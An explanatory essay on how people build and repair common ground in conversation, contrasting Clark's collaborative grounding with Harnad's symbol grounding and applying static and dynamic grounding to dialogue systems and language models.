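# Dynamic and static grounding in dialogue: how shared understanding is built and repaired

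## What is common ground, and why must people in conversation build it?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants in a conversation share and take each other to share. Grounding is the process by which they work together to add what one of them says to their common ground. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the study of language use in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a theory of it in the 1970s. In the 1980s, the psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues studied how people establish it in actual conversations.

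Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss an exchange from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of spoken English. A man they call Alan says to Barbara, with some stumbling, "do you and your husband have a car". Barbara pauses and replies "have a car?" Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not yet asked his question in the first turn, although he had under the standard theory of speech acts. He had uttered an interrogative sentence, but he could tell from Barbara's query that she had not understood him. Alan and Barbara could believe that he had asked her whether she and her husband had a car only once he had said "yeah" and she was ready to answer.

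This depends on what "ask" means. It can mean just uttering an interrogative sentence, or getting the hearer to recognise what one wants to know. Clark and Brennan intend the second. J. L. Austin, the founder of speech act theory, had already held that a speaker has not warned someone who did not hear the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* reports this view and a doubt about how far it extends. If Bill says that the station is closed, unaware that Lisa has left the room, he has not told her so, but he has arguably still asserted it. The safest version of the claim about Alan is therefore that he and Barbara did not yet share his question, whatever he did by speaking.

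### Why knowing the same thing is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to distinguish common ground from information that people merely happen to have in common. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground, and Fred could have asked Barney where to take her for dinner without first explaining that she was coming.

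Mutual belief is the usual way to state the difference. Two people mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, each believes that the other believes that they themselves believe it, and so on without end. If E(p) means "everyone in the group believes p", mutual belief in p requires every formula in the endless series E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on.

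Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, argue that even ordinary phrases seem to need the later levels. In their example, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy cinema that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" The referent of her phrase, the thing she is using it to pick out, is *Monkey Business*.

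If only Ann saw the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so she needs to know that he knows about it. Suppose Bob circled the correction in red pen and Ann later saw his circle, but he does not know that she has seen the late edition. He will assume that she is still going by the early one and again think of *A Day at the Races*, so Ann must also know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall then change the story so that she does. Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and watches, unobserved, while Bob finds her mark. He now knows that she knows, but he does not know that she saw him looking. He will suppose that she thinks he still expects *A Day at the Races*, and he may conclude that she means that film. However many levels Ann checks, a similar story can make her reference fail at the next one.

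Clark and Marshall call the result the mutual knowledge paradox. If Ann has to check every level, and each check takes some time, she will never finish. Yet people produce phrases like hers in a few seconds. For a group of n people, even the first four levels contain n + n² + n³ + n⁴ separate beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calculates this as 30 for two people, 120 for three and over 11,000 for ten.

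People could avoid checking endless levels of knowledge by stopping at the fourth, since the higher levels very probably hold when it does. Clark and Marshall allow that people sometimes do this, but they doubt that it is the normal method, because people easily lose track of anything more complex than the fourth level. They also cite a study in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could deal with relations of the form "A knows that B knows", although children of six to eight use definite phrases properly much of the time. The study required children to talk explicitly about thoughts, which is harder than having them, and Clark and Marshall do not claim that it settles the matter.

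Their better argument is that the same evidence supports every level. Ann's best evidence for the third level would be that she and Bob read the correction together. That event supports the fourth level, and the fortieth, just as well, so she has no reason to check each one separately.

### How people infer mutual belief

Clark and Marshall show how a single event can do this with an example they adapt from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is attending at the same time as she is, and that he is rational and will draw the conclusions she would draw in his place. She sees the candle, so she knows it is there. Since Bob is attending too, she knows that he knows it is there. Bob will have reasoned the same way about her, so she also knows that he knows that she knows. Either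 of them could continue this reasoning indefinitely, but neither has to.

The general form comes from David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. Some state of affairs b, the basis, makes p mutually known in a group if:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that b holds;
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

These conditions are finite in number, and they imply the endless list, given suitable assumptions about everyone's rationality. Lewis called that list "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Clark (1996) quotes this remark in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, to answer theorists who rejected mutual belief because nobody could think through the whole list.

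Clark and Marshall say that common ground can be based on shared perception, shared conversation, shared membership of a community, or a mixture of these. They add that the weaker the evidence, the more the speaker has to assume.

| Basis | Example | What Ann must assume about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Shared perception | Both look at a candle, and Ann says "this candle" | He is attending when she is, and he is rational |
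| Shared conversation | Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", then speaks of "the candle" | The same, and he understood the first mention and can recall it |
| Shared community | Ann mentions George Washington to a fellow American | They mutually know that both belong to the community, and everyone in it knows of Washington |
| A mixture | "I bought a candle yesterday, but the wick had broken off" | Whatever "the candle" required, and the general knowledge that candles have wicks |

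Ann can rely on community membership even with a stranger, and people are good at judging what members of a community know. Clark's chapter describes experiments in which Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed Columbia University students pictures of fifteen public figures and asked them to rate how identifiable each would be to other Columbia students. The ratings correlated at .95 with how often students could name the person. Woody Allen scored 93 percent and the financier Carl Icahn 7. The students also relied on their own knowledge. Those who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much more identifiable than the other students did. The students were all judging their own community, which is presumably the easiest one to judge.

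Shared conversation has a different weakness as a basis for mutual belief. It works only if the listener has understood what was said, and the speaker cannot see that directly. Ann can see what Bob is looking at when they look at the candle together, but when she tells him about a candle, she has to assume that he understood her. Alan wrongly assumed the same of Barbara when he mentioned the car.

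Some philosophers find the regress less threatening than Clark and Marshall did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground objects that a short formula can represent an infinite list, so nobody would need infinitely many checks to establish it. On this view, the difficulty is whether anyone could have infinitely many distinct beliefs. Lewis's account avoids that difficulty too, because his conditions supply reasons to believe. People can have such reasons at every level while forming beliefs at only the first few, as many as their minds can handle. The most sensible reading of "and so on without end" in the definition of mutual belief therefore seems to be that a good basis entitles people to every level, and they work out as many as they need.

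### When each person is wrong about what both believe

People can also draw different conclusions from the same basis about what they share. Clark imagines himself on a beach with his son, holding a shell. He assumes they both think it is a snail shell, while his son assumes they both think it is a conch. Each acts on his own assumption, and neither notices the mismatch until Clark later asks, "What did you think of the snail shell?" and his son replies, "What snail shell?"

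Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives a precise account of such cases. In his basic model, common ground is mutual belief, which he calls common belief, and a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. Two people's presuppositions can differ, but only if at least one of them has a false belief. He also shows that something is common belief in a group if and only if every member believes that it is common belief. If even one member doesn't believe this, it isn't common ground, however confident the others are, so Alan could not have made his question common ground by himself.

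### Stalnaker and Clark on how an utterance gets in

Stalnaker describes conversation as a way of narrowing down how the world might be. The possible worlds that the participants treat as open at a given moment make up the context set. An assertion removes the worlds in which it is false, so if C is the context set and P is the set of worlds in which the assertion is true, the new context set is C ∩ P. Suppose Betty and Barney agree that the day will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. If Betty says that it will be, her assertion removes the worlds with a chilly afternoon. The worlds are removed "provided that there are no objections from the other participants" (Stalnaker's 1978 paper on assertion, quoted in Sider's teaching handout *Stalnaker on Assertion*).

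Stalnaker later described a speech act as normally a "manifest event", meaning that everyone present recognises that it has happened and recognises that the others do too. He compared it to a power cut. When the lights go out in a room where two people are sitting, it immediately becomes common belief between them that the lights have gone out. If it is already common belief that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped.

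Clark and Brennan list Stalnaker's 1978 paper among accounts in which speakers need only watch for negative evidence, meaning signs that the listener has misheard or misunderstood, and assume success if they find none. They argue that if we worked this way, we "would often accept information we had little justification for accepting". In their view, people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or an answer that fits the question. They continue until they reach the grounding criterion, which is a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. People do not wait for perfect understanding, which is never reached.

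The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. If a listener misunderstands, they don't share the speaker's belief, so by Stalnaker's own definition the content has not become common belief, whether or not anyone objects. Clark and Brennan count unbroken attention as positive evidence of understanding, so a silent listener who is plainly following may meet their standard too. Stalnaker was working out the logic of common ground, and he says his framework is highly idealised. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) criticise this idealisation. They argue that theorists in this tradition treat each utterance as though listeners understood it clearly and completely, while researchers who study real conversation find that many utterances stay half understood until somebody corrects or expands them.

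The two accounts differ on what a speaker may conclude when no one objects. Suppose Alan had said "we have a car" and Barbara had misheard the last word but kept quiet. It would have been manifest to both that he had spoken, but not what he had meant, and her silence would have misled him. Barbara might instead understand Alan but think he is mistaken. They would then share the knowledge that he had made the claim, but not the belief itself. Stalnaker's condition concerns this kind of rejection, while Clark's concerns the earlier step of understanding, since nobody can sensibly accept or reject a claim they have not understood.

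People must build common ground because neither speaker can inspect it and speaking does not guarantee it. They start with a good deal of it, from their communities and from what they can both see, and in some settings that is all they have. Radio reporters, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, get no feedback and have to estimate beforehand what their listeners will know. Alan, by contrast, was face to face with Barbara, and they corrected his question in two short turns. Static grounding means treating what is shared as given in advance, so that language need only be linked to a fixed source, such as a database or an image. Dynamic grounding means building common ground during the interaction, through acknowledgement, clarification and repair (dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding). Both differ from symbol grounding, which is the connection between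 a symbol and what it stands for in the world.

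## How does reaching shared understanding differ from linking words to things?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asks how someone could learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one string of characters with more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. An adult who speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient languages. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

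Harnad was criticising a theory, then influential in psychology and AI, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A program that works this way may produce sentences about horses that make sense to us, but we supply the meaning, as we do when we read a book. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself. Defenders of the theory replied that the system only needs to be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

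Harnad's own solution starts from the difference between telling horses apart and recognising something as a horse. People can tell two horses apart by comparing "iconic representations", which preserve the shapes that the horses cast on the retina. Because these shapes blend into one another and a horse can look much like a mule, recognition also needs a "categorical representation", which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything people might confuse with them. People learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn them too. The names of such categories are the elementary symbols, and descriptions can then introduce further words. For example, someone who can pick out horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a sentence describing it as a horse with stripes.

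Harnad's account of linking the word "horse" to horses needs only one person, apart from whoever supplies the word. The link runs from the horse, through the eye, to a change inside the learner, and Harnad calls it "a purely causal connection". Clark studied people who already have such links but still have to understand each other.

| | Symbol grounding (Harnad) | Grounding (Clark) |
|---|---|---|
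| What is connected | A word and the things it stands for | What a speaker means and what the listener takes the speaker to mean |
| Who does the work | One learner, through perception and experience | The participants together, over several turns |
| What counts as success | The learner reliably picks out the right things | Mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes |
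| What failure looks like | The learner calls a mule a horse, or can explain "horse" only with more words | The participants carry on with different ideas of what one of them meant, often without noticing |

### Two blue cups

Suppose Maya and Tom are packing up a kitchen, and Maya calls from the next room, "Can you wrap the blue cup?" She means the one on the shelf, but Tom hasn't noticed it and wraps a blue cup he sees by the sink. Both know what "blue" and "cup" mean, and each has linked Maya's phrase to a real blue cup. But Tom doesn't believe that Maya means the cup on the shelf, so mutual belief fails at the first level, even though both think they have understood each other.

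Harnad's account covers words for categories. Tom could find out which blue cup Maya has in mind today by asking, "The one by the sink?" Getting better at recognising blue cups would not help him, because the category does not determine which one she means.

Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, discuss a 2017 computer model that made a similar mistake. In the game GuessWhat?!, one player asks yes-or-no questions to work out which object in a picture the other player has in mind. In one game between two people, the questioner established that the target was one of four women at the back, asked whether she was the first from the right, and was told no. The questioner then asked, "Is it the second one?" The model answered the other nine questions in this game correctly but got this one wrong. Going by the picture alone, "the second one" would be a much more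 prominent man. The players had agreed to count along the row of women, so what the phrase referred to depended on their earlier turns as well as on the image.

Shared understanding can also fail where there is nothing to perceive. In 2020, Benotti and Blackburn played AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on the early language model GPT-2. The game described a purse holding seven gold coins, but when the player asked for a count, it gave eighty-one. The player pointed out the discrepancy and asked how many there really were, and the story moved on to an inn. Benotti and Blackburn tried this several times and never got a reply that addressed the inconsistency, such as an explanation that the character had at first seen only some of the coins. Better perception could not have helped, because the coins were fictional and the player needed the program to confirm or correct its earlier statements.

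### Looking up an answer, or first settling the question

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, brought this contrast to natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. They observe that researchers in the field use "grounding" for almost any linking of text to data or images, whereas cognitive scientists use the word much as Clark does. Chandu and colleagues express the difference as one between static and dynamic grounding, terms that a later study of negotiating AI agents takes up. Static grounding has four steps:

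1. The human asks the agent a question.
2. The agent queries its data.
3. The agent retrieves an answer and puts it into words.
4. The agent delivers the answer.

When a user asks an agent for a weather report, for example, both take the accuracy of the database for granted, and the database serves as their common ground. The agent succeeds if it links the question to the right entry.

Dynamic grounding has six steps because the human and the agent have a short exchange between the question and the query. The agent asks for clarification or acknowledges the question, and the human clarifies or confirms. They repeat this until they have established common ground. The agent queries the data only after that, then composes and delivers an answer.

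If someone in England asks for tomorrow's weather in Cambridge, an agent that goes straight to its database may return an accurate forecast for Cambridge, Massachusetts. Tom made the same mistake with the cup, and the agent could avoid it by asking one short question.

An agent does not always need to check its understanding before it responds, however. Benotti and Blackburn quote an exchange from a dataset in which a person played a digital assistant. The user asked when "my planning meeting" was, learned that it was with Grace at noon, and replied, "Sorry, I meant all-hands." The answer gave the user a chance to correct the question. A weather agent could likewise name the city in its forecast and let the user object, since a wrong forecast does little harm. An agent about to buy a train ticket should ask first. Clark's grounding criterion allows for this difference, because the purpose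 determines how much understanding is enough.

Chandu and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize dynamic grounding, which they consider more general and closer to real experience. It is more general because static grounding is the special case in which nobody needs to clarify anything. In dynamic grounding, the agent still has to link words to data, and it still relies on the database. For example, once it has established which Cambridge the user means, it must also find the forecast to be of help.

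What counts as correct can differ between the two kinds of grounding. Chandu and colleagues point out that people who talk repeatedly develop shortcuts, and that what a term means to them "need not be the same as the ground truth". If Maya and Tom have come to call a green cup "the blue cup", they would both get it wrong on a colour-naming test, but they would still understand each other when packing the kitchen.

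### Three uses of "static"

Not all later writers use "static" as Chandu and colleagues do. The survey *Building Common Ground in Dialogue* (Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, 2025) divides the field into "static-symbolic" and "dynamic-collaborative" grounding, which puts Chandu and colleagues' static grounding in the same class as symbol grounding. The two are similar in that neither involves negotiation over meaning.

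Merging the two ideas still causes trouble. The entries in a weather database are themselves symbols, so an agent that matches the word "rain" to the right row has only linked one symbol to another, as Harnad's dictionary does. It has not connected the word to rain. Conversely, a robot with a camera might learn to recognise rain from a person who corrects its mistakes, and so achieve symbol grounding through dynamic grounding.

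Udagawa and Aizawa (2021), in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, use "static" for a scene that does not change. They built on a game in which two players see overlapping parts of a field of grey dots and must choose the same dot by exchanging typed messages. In the original version, where the dots stay still, one player describes three dots in a line. The partner can't see them and suggests a large dot under a smaller, darker one. The first player checks whether the larger dot is slightly to the left, and they choose it. Udagawa and Aizawa call this version static, although the players do plenty of dynamic grounding.

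In their own version, the dots move and each player's view shifts between rounds, so the players must update their common ground as well as create it. Over 5,617 dialogues, the two players chose the same dot as each other in an average of 3.31 consecutive rounds out of a possible five. They sent 11.7 messages per dialogue, compared with 4.8 in the original game, but they played an average of 3.77 rounds, so they sent only about three messages per round. Some later messages were as short as "same again?", which makes sense only if the players remember their previous choice.

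Chandu and colleagues' sense is the most useful of the three for studying conversation, because it concerns what the participants assume they share rather than whether the thing they are discussing changes. Two people can misunderstand each other about a still scene, and users of a database can keep taking it as given even if it changes every minute.

### The case that symbol grounding comes first

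In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about large language models. Such a model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers as it learns to predict the next piece. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols Harnad had in mind. But a model that learns only from text still appears to have nothing to connect them to except other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the Vector Grounding Problem.

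They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation may be linked to something in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a conversational partner's interpretation or to entries in a knowledge base. They call the link to the world "referential grounding", and they argue that only this solves the problem. Conversation alone cannot solve it, because two speakers who align their interpretations must already have interpretations that are about something. Otherwise, the speakers only link one set of representations to another.

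Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the difference by adapting a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands talk by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them both. In the adapted version, the castaways may never notice. The octopus could acknowledge what they said, ask for clarification and confirm without linking the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

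Coelho Mollo and Millière also apply the argument to Harnad, since a copy of a shape on the retina is another representation. In their view, a representation is about something only because of its causes and history. Edges in a scene cause certain neurons in the visual cortex to fire, and evolution selected those neurons for detecting edges, so it is an error if they fire when there is no edge. Anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. They argue that some language models meet these conditions, particularly those trained further on human feedback. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, and that any grounding the models have comes from humans.

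### The case that conversation shapes the link

Larsson (2016), in *Connecting Language, Perception and Interaction using Type Theory with Records*, describes symbol grounding as a side-effect of grounding in Clark's sense, because people who clarify and correct in order to understand each other also change what their words refer to. Larsson gives several examples of parents correcting children's words. In one, a child called Naomi said "mittens", and her father replied "gloves". Naomi could see the gloves, but she had to learn where English speakers draw the line between gloves and mittens from people who used the words.

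A single remark can both link words to a thing and build shared understanding. *Symbol, Conversational, and Societal Grounding with a Toy Robot* (Kennington and Plane, 2017) gives the example of a child who hears an adult call an object a "pine cone." The child links the words to how the object looks and feels, and the child and adult also establish that the child has now heard what it is called.

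Larsson works out the mechanism in a small game. Player A puts an object on a framed surface and says "left" or "right". Player B judges the object's position independently and says "okay" if the two agree. If they disagree, B assumes that A is right, says "aha" and adjusts. B's understanding of "right" is a perceptron, a very simple classifier. It multiplies the object's two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, by two weights and adds the results:

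w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

B counts the object as being to the right if the sum exceeds the threshold t. At the start, the weights are 0.800 and 0.010 and the threshold is 0.090. An object at (0.900, 0.100) scores 0.721, so B agrees that it is to the right. After each round, B updates each weight by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(oₜ − o)xᵢ

where oₜ is 1 if A called the object "right" and 0 otherwise, o is B's own verdict on the same scale, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If they agree, oₜ − o is zero and B learns nothing. In Larsson's example, A then says "right" of an object that B had not counted as being to the right, and the weights become 0.808 and 0.200.

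That correction also affects objects nobody has mentioned. An object at (0, 0.900) would have scored 0.009 before the correction and scores 0.180 after it, so B would now call it "right" too. B can find out whether A agrees only by continuing to play. Larsson expects that if the players took turns as the authority, they would converge on a meaning of "right" that neither may have had at the start.

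B starts the game able to see the object, measure its position and tell which object A is talking about. Conversation moves the boundary of a category within a space that perception supplies.

In 2005, Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme gave conversation a larger role in simulations that *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reviews. One agent saw four colours and named a target, and the other had to pick it out. The agents formed both their colour categories and their words as they played, and they could succeed only if they coordinated both. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects to claims that interacting robots solve Harnad's problem in this way. It argues that the robots' programmers decide what counts as communicative success, so it is unclear to whom the success belongs, and that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". This is a good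 objection to the claim that such agents understand their words, but it matters less to the question of how a group comes to divide up the colours in the same way.

### Borrowed meanings

Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at a tree and asks, "Is that an elm?", the question is still about elms. In *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006) use this example, from Hilary Putnam, to conclude that perceptual links are neither necessary nor sufficient for a speaker to mean something by a word. The speaker borrows the meaning from other people, who may have borrowed it in turn, and the chain ends with someone who has had contact with elms.

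Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument establishes that somebody must have a link to the world that does not come from talk, but it does not follow that every speaker needs such a link for every word. They accept that the same word may connect to the world differently for different speakers, who then have to work together to calibrate what they refer to. A community therefore needs symbol grounding first, but an individual can get many of its results through conversation.

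According to DeVault and colleagues, a speaker who borrows a word must use it to represent what the other speaker meant by it, and must try to reconcile their own beliefs and perceptions with what others say. The octopus would probably fail the first condition, since it may not realise that the signals mean anything. COREF, a dialogue system that DeVault and colleagues built, fails the second. It counted a rectangle as a square if the length was at most slightly greater than the width, and it told a user that the target object was a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and later objected, "there is no square". COREF went on to say that the square was solid. People make similar mistakes about elms, and DeVault and colleagues criticise COREF for ignoring the correction, not for the mistake itself.

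Building on this argument, Benotti and Blackburn would attribute meaning to a dialogue system if it committed to negotiating what it meant whenever its perception or memory failed. They also cite research on infants about a year old. A baby who says "doll!" and gets every toy in reach, including the doll, will often pick up the doll and repeat the word. Benotti and Blackburn take this to show that babies care about being understood as well as getting what they asked for. If so, children start repairing misunderstandings while they are still learning what most words stand for.

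## How does an utterance become part of common ground?

Adults also work at being understood, and *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) describes how. In one example, Ann says "She's leaving" to Bob, meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and miss it, hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane or that Connie is leaving her husband. Whatever they say next will build on the misunderstanding.

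Clark and Schaefer compare telling somebody something to shaking hands. Ann cannot shake Bob's hand unless he does his part, and moving an unconscious man's hand up and down is a different act. Similarly, Ann can utter a sentence alone but needs Bob's participation to tell him anything. Together they produce a contribution, which consists of an utterance and the exchange that establishes that the listener understood it.

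### Presenting and accepting

A contribution begins with the presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. He assumes that if she gives evidence of at least a certain strength, he can believe that she understands what he means. In the acceptance phase, she gives evidence that she believes she understands, and she assumes that once he registers this evidence, he will also believe that she understands. Both are trying to meet the grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that she has understood him well enough for current purposes.

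When the speaker finishes, the listener may be in any of four states:

- State 0: she did not notice that he said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he said something but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly but did not understand what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of the same utterance, and her reply helps the speaker find the problem. In one conversation from the London-Lund corpus, one man asks another, "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off. The other man says "pardon", which indicates that he is in state 1 for the whole question, so the first man repeats all of it. If he had said "Norman who?", the first man would have had to explain only the name.

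Alan's question about the car, from the same corpus, went through both phases in four turns:

1. Alan presents the question. He says "um" and starts a word that he abandons before "car", so Barbara has to work out which sounds belong to the sentence he intends.
2. Barbara opens the acceptance phase with "have a car?" Clark and Brennan judge that she is in state 3 for the first part of the question and state 2 for its last phrase. Her query is also a presentation, because Alan has to understand what she is asking.
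3. Alan says "yeah". He thereby accepts her query and answers it, and "yeah" is a small presentation of its own.
4. Barbara says "no". By starting her answer she accepts "yeah", closes the side exchange and gives evidence that she now understands the original question. Her "no" also presents the next contribution, which is the answer.

Barbara's query and Alan's "yeah" are therefore part of the acceptance phase of a larger contribution. Clark and Schaefer draw such structures as trees, in which a contribution can contain others that can themselves contain more.

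The analyst infers these states, and this case could be interpreted differently. Alan's "yeah" confirmed Barbara's words without explaining them, and that was all she needed. So she may have been unsure whether she had heard him correctly, which would put her nearer to state 1.

Barbara's "no" completes the acceptance phase only if Alan lets it stand. In another conversation, one speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the partner answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The partner's answer had looked like the start of a new contribution but turned out to be a failed attempt to accept the question. Clark and Schaefer conclude that participants can tell only in retrospect where one contribution ended and the next began.

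### What counts as evidence of understanding

Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the listener does |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on looking and listening as before |
| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever ought to come next, such as the answer to a question |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" or "yeah" |
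| Demonstration | Shows what she took the speaker to mean, for example by paraphrasing |
| Display | Repeats some or all of the speaker's words |

An answer gives more evidence of understanding than its place in the ranking suggests. In one example from the corpus, a speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and is told that it is about a hundred miles. The person answering does not ask for a repeat, and the reply shows that they recognised the utterance as a question and took it to be about distance. A reply can also reveal a misunderstanding. When Groucho Marx says, "Ravelli, I want you to meet Mr. Jones", Chico agrees and asks where he should meet him, which shows that he has taken an introduction as a request to meet Mr. Jones somewhere else.

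However, the next contribution has to be relevant. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a speaker is describing some students, including a boy from the school Gordonstoun. The partner asks for the boy's name, but the speaker moves on to the other students and the partner doesn't pursue the question. On Clark and Schaefer's account, the partner uttered the question but did not succeed in contributing it to the conversation.

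Speakers need positive evidence because a listener may be silent in any of the four states. A listener in state 0, for example, cannot object because she does not know that anyone has spoken.

Positive evidence can mislead too. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains why listeners sometimes pretend to understand. Asking what a speaker meant may imply that he expressed himself badly, or reveal that the listener lacks knowledge she ought to have. Asking also takes more work than nodding, and she may trust that she will understand later or that it will not matter if she doesn't. Clark and Schaefer mention half-listening spouses, whose partners may reasonably ask, "Are you really listening?"

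People give evidence of understanding very often. Clark and Schaefer cite counts of the London-Lund conversations showing that a new turn began after a median of 13 words. In turns of 30 words or more, the listener gave an acknowledgement after a median of nine words. Most acknowledgements came at or near the end of a phrase or clause, and 45 percent overlapped with the speaker's words. Contributions of this size are long enough to ask or assert something and short enough that misunderstandings do not pile up. These counts fit the model well, but they show only that speakers receive frequent evidence, and speakers might manage with less.

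### Why acknowledgements come to an end

If every signal needs accepting, an acknowledgement needs accepting too. When Ann says that she is leaving tomorrow and Bob says "m", Ann would have to accept his "m" with another "m", Bob would have to accept hers, and they would never get to the next topic. Clark and Schaefer answer this problem with the strength of evidence principle. If a listener accepts an utterance with evidence e₀, and the speaker accepts e₀ with evidence e₁, both expect e₁ to be weaker than e₀.

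In their example, one person reads out a book number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. The first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much". The repetition is a display, "yes" is an acknowledgement, and "thanks very much" starts the next contribution, which ends the chain. Clark and Schaefer report that such chains rarely go beyond two or three cycles. Clark and Brennan add that the two weakest kinds of evidence require no separate presentation. Barbara needed to say nothing extra to accept Alan's "yeah", because she had to answer him anyway.

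Continued attention is very important to this argument because it is how a speaker normally accepts a nod or an "uh huh". It is also the only kind of evidence that Clark and Schaefer could not check, because the London-Lund conversations are sound recordings and the transcripts include no gestures or eye contact. Clark and Schaefer therefore had to assume that speakers accept acknowledgements this way.

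### Sharing the work

According to an older principle of least effort, which Clark and Brennan trace partly to Paul Grice's maxims, speakers should be brief and give exactly as much information as the purpose requires. A speaker who follows it works out the shortest utterance the listener will readily understand, then produces it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs replaced it with the principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it.

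The difference shows when a speaker says something he knows is inadequate. The older principle rules this out, but Clark and Brennan give three reasons why people do it.

People in conversation are short of time, so one may finish the other's utterance. For example, someone says "That tree has, uh, uh", and the partner supplies "tentworms". The speaker might have found the word alone, but both would have had to wait.

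Speakers make errors. Alan could have avoided his false start by planning the sentence more carefully, but he would have had to pause longer before speaking. Correcting it as he spoke took very little effort.

Speakers do not know what the listener knows. For example, a speaker telling a story mentions "a man called Annegra?" with rising intonation and a slight pause. The partner says "yeah, Allegra", which confirms who the man is and corrects his name, and the story continues. The speaker could not have worked out alone whether the partner would recognise the name.

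Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also use the principle to explain why people prefer to correct themselves, since a correction by the listener usually adds at least one turn. They tested their account by having pairs of students arrange abstract figures, and found many of the improvised and provisional phrases that the older principle excludes. This is good evidence against the older principle but weaker evidence that people minimise joint effort, because nobody has a common scale for adding up a speaker's planning, a listener's puzzlement and an extra turn.

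### How purpose changes the method

The grounding criterion depends on what people are doing. In an example from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a man tells a woman where he lives. If they are breaking the ice at a party, she can ignore most of the details, but if she has to find the house, she needs to get them right. Two people can also set different criteria in the same conversation. A father teaching his five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking long after the boy thinks he understands.

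The rest of an instruction about a physical object is of little use until the listener has found the right object. Clark and Brennan take an example from a study by Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a pump. The instructor says, "Take the spout", describes it as the little one like the end of an oil can, and pauses. The instructor explains where to put it only after the partner says "okay". Clark and Brennan call this a referential instalment, because the speaker makes sure the partner has identified the object before saying anything else about it.

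English has a construction that seems suited to checking that a partner has understood a reference before the sentence continues. For example, an instructor says, "Okay now, the small blue cap we talked about before?", waits for a "yeah", and continues, "Put that over the hole". In the London-Lund corpus, partners responded to 29 percent of such opening phrases before the speaker went on. The speaker paused after another 52 percent. Partners may have nodded during those pauses, but the recordings don't show whether they did.

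People use other methods when the exact words matter. Clark and Brennan describe an earlier study by Clark and Schaefer of calls to British directory enquiries, the telephone service that gave out numbers. Customers repeated the number back over 70 percent of the time, and operators often did the same with names, towns and streets. The operators always split numbers of seven or more digits into their conventional groups, which are easier to remember. People spell names out or clarify them in some other way, as when a Mr Persian-Omo explains that his name is Persian as in the carpet and Omo as in the detergent.

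When a listener repeats what they heard, both people can notice a mistake that a "yes" would have hidden. In one exchange, a speaker gives the address "forty-nine Skipton Place", and the partner repeats the number as "Forty-one". The speaker then says "nine" twice, and the partner gets it right.

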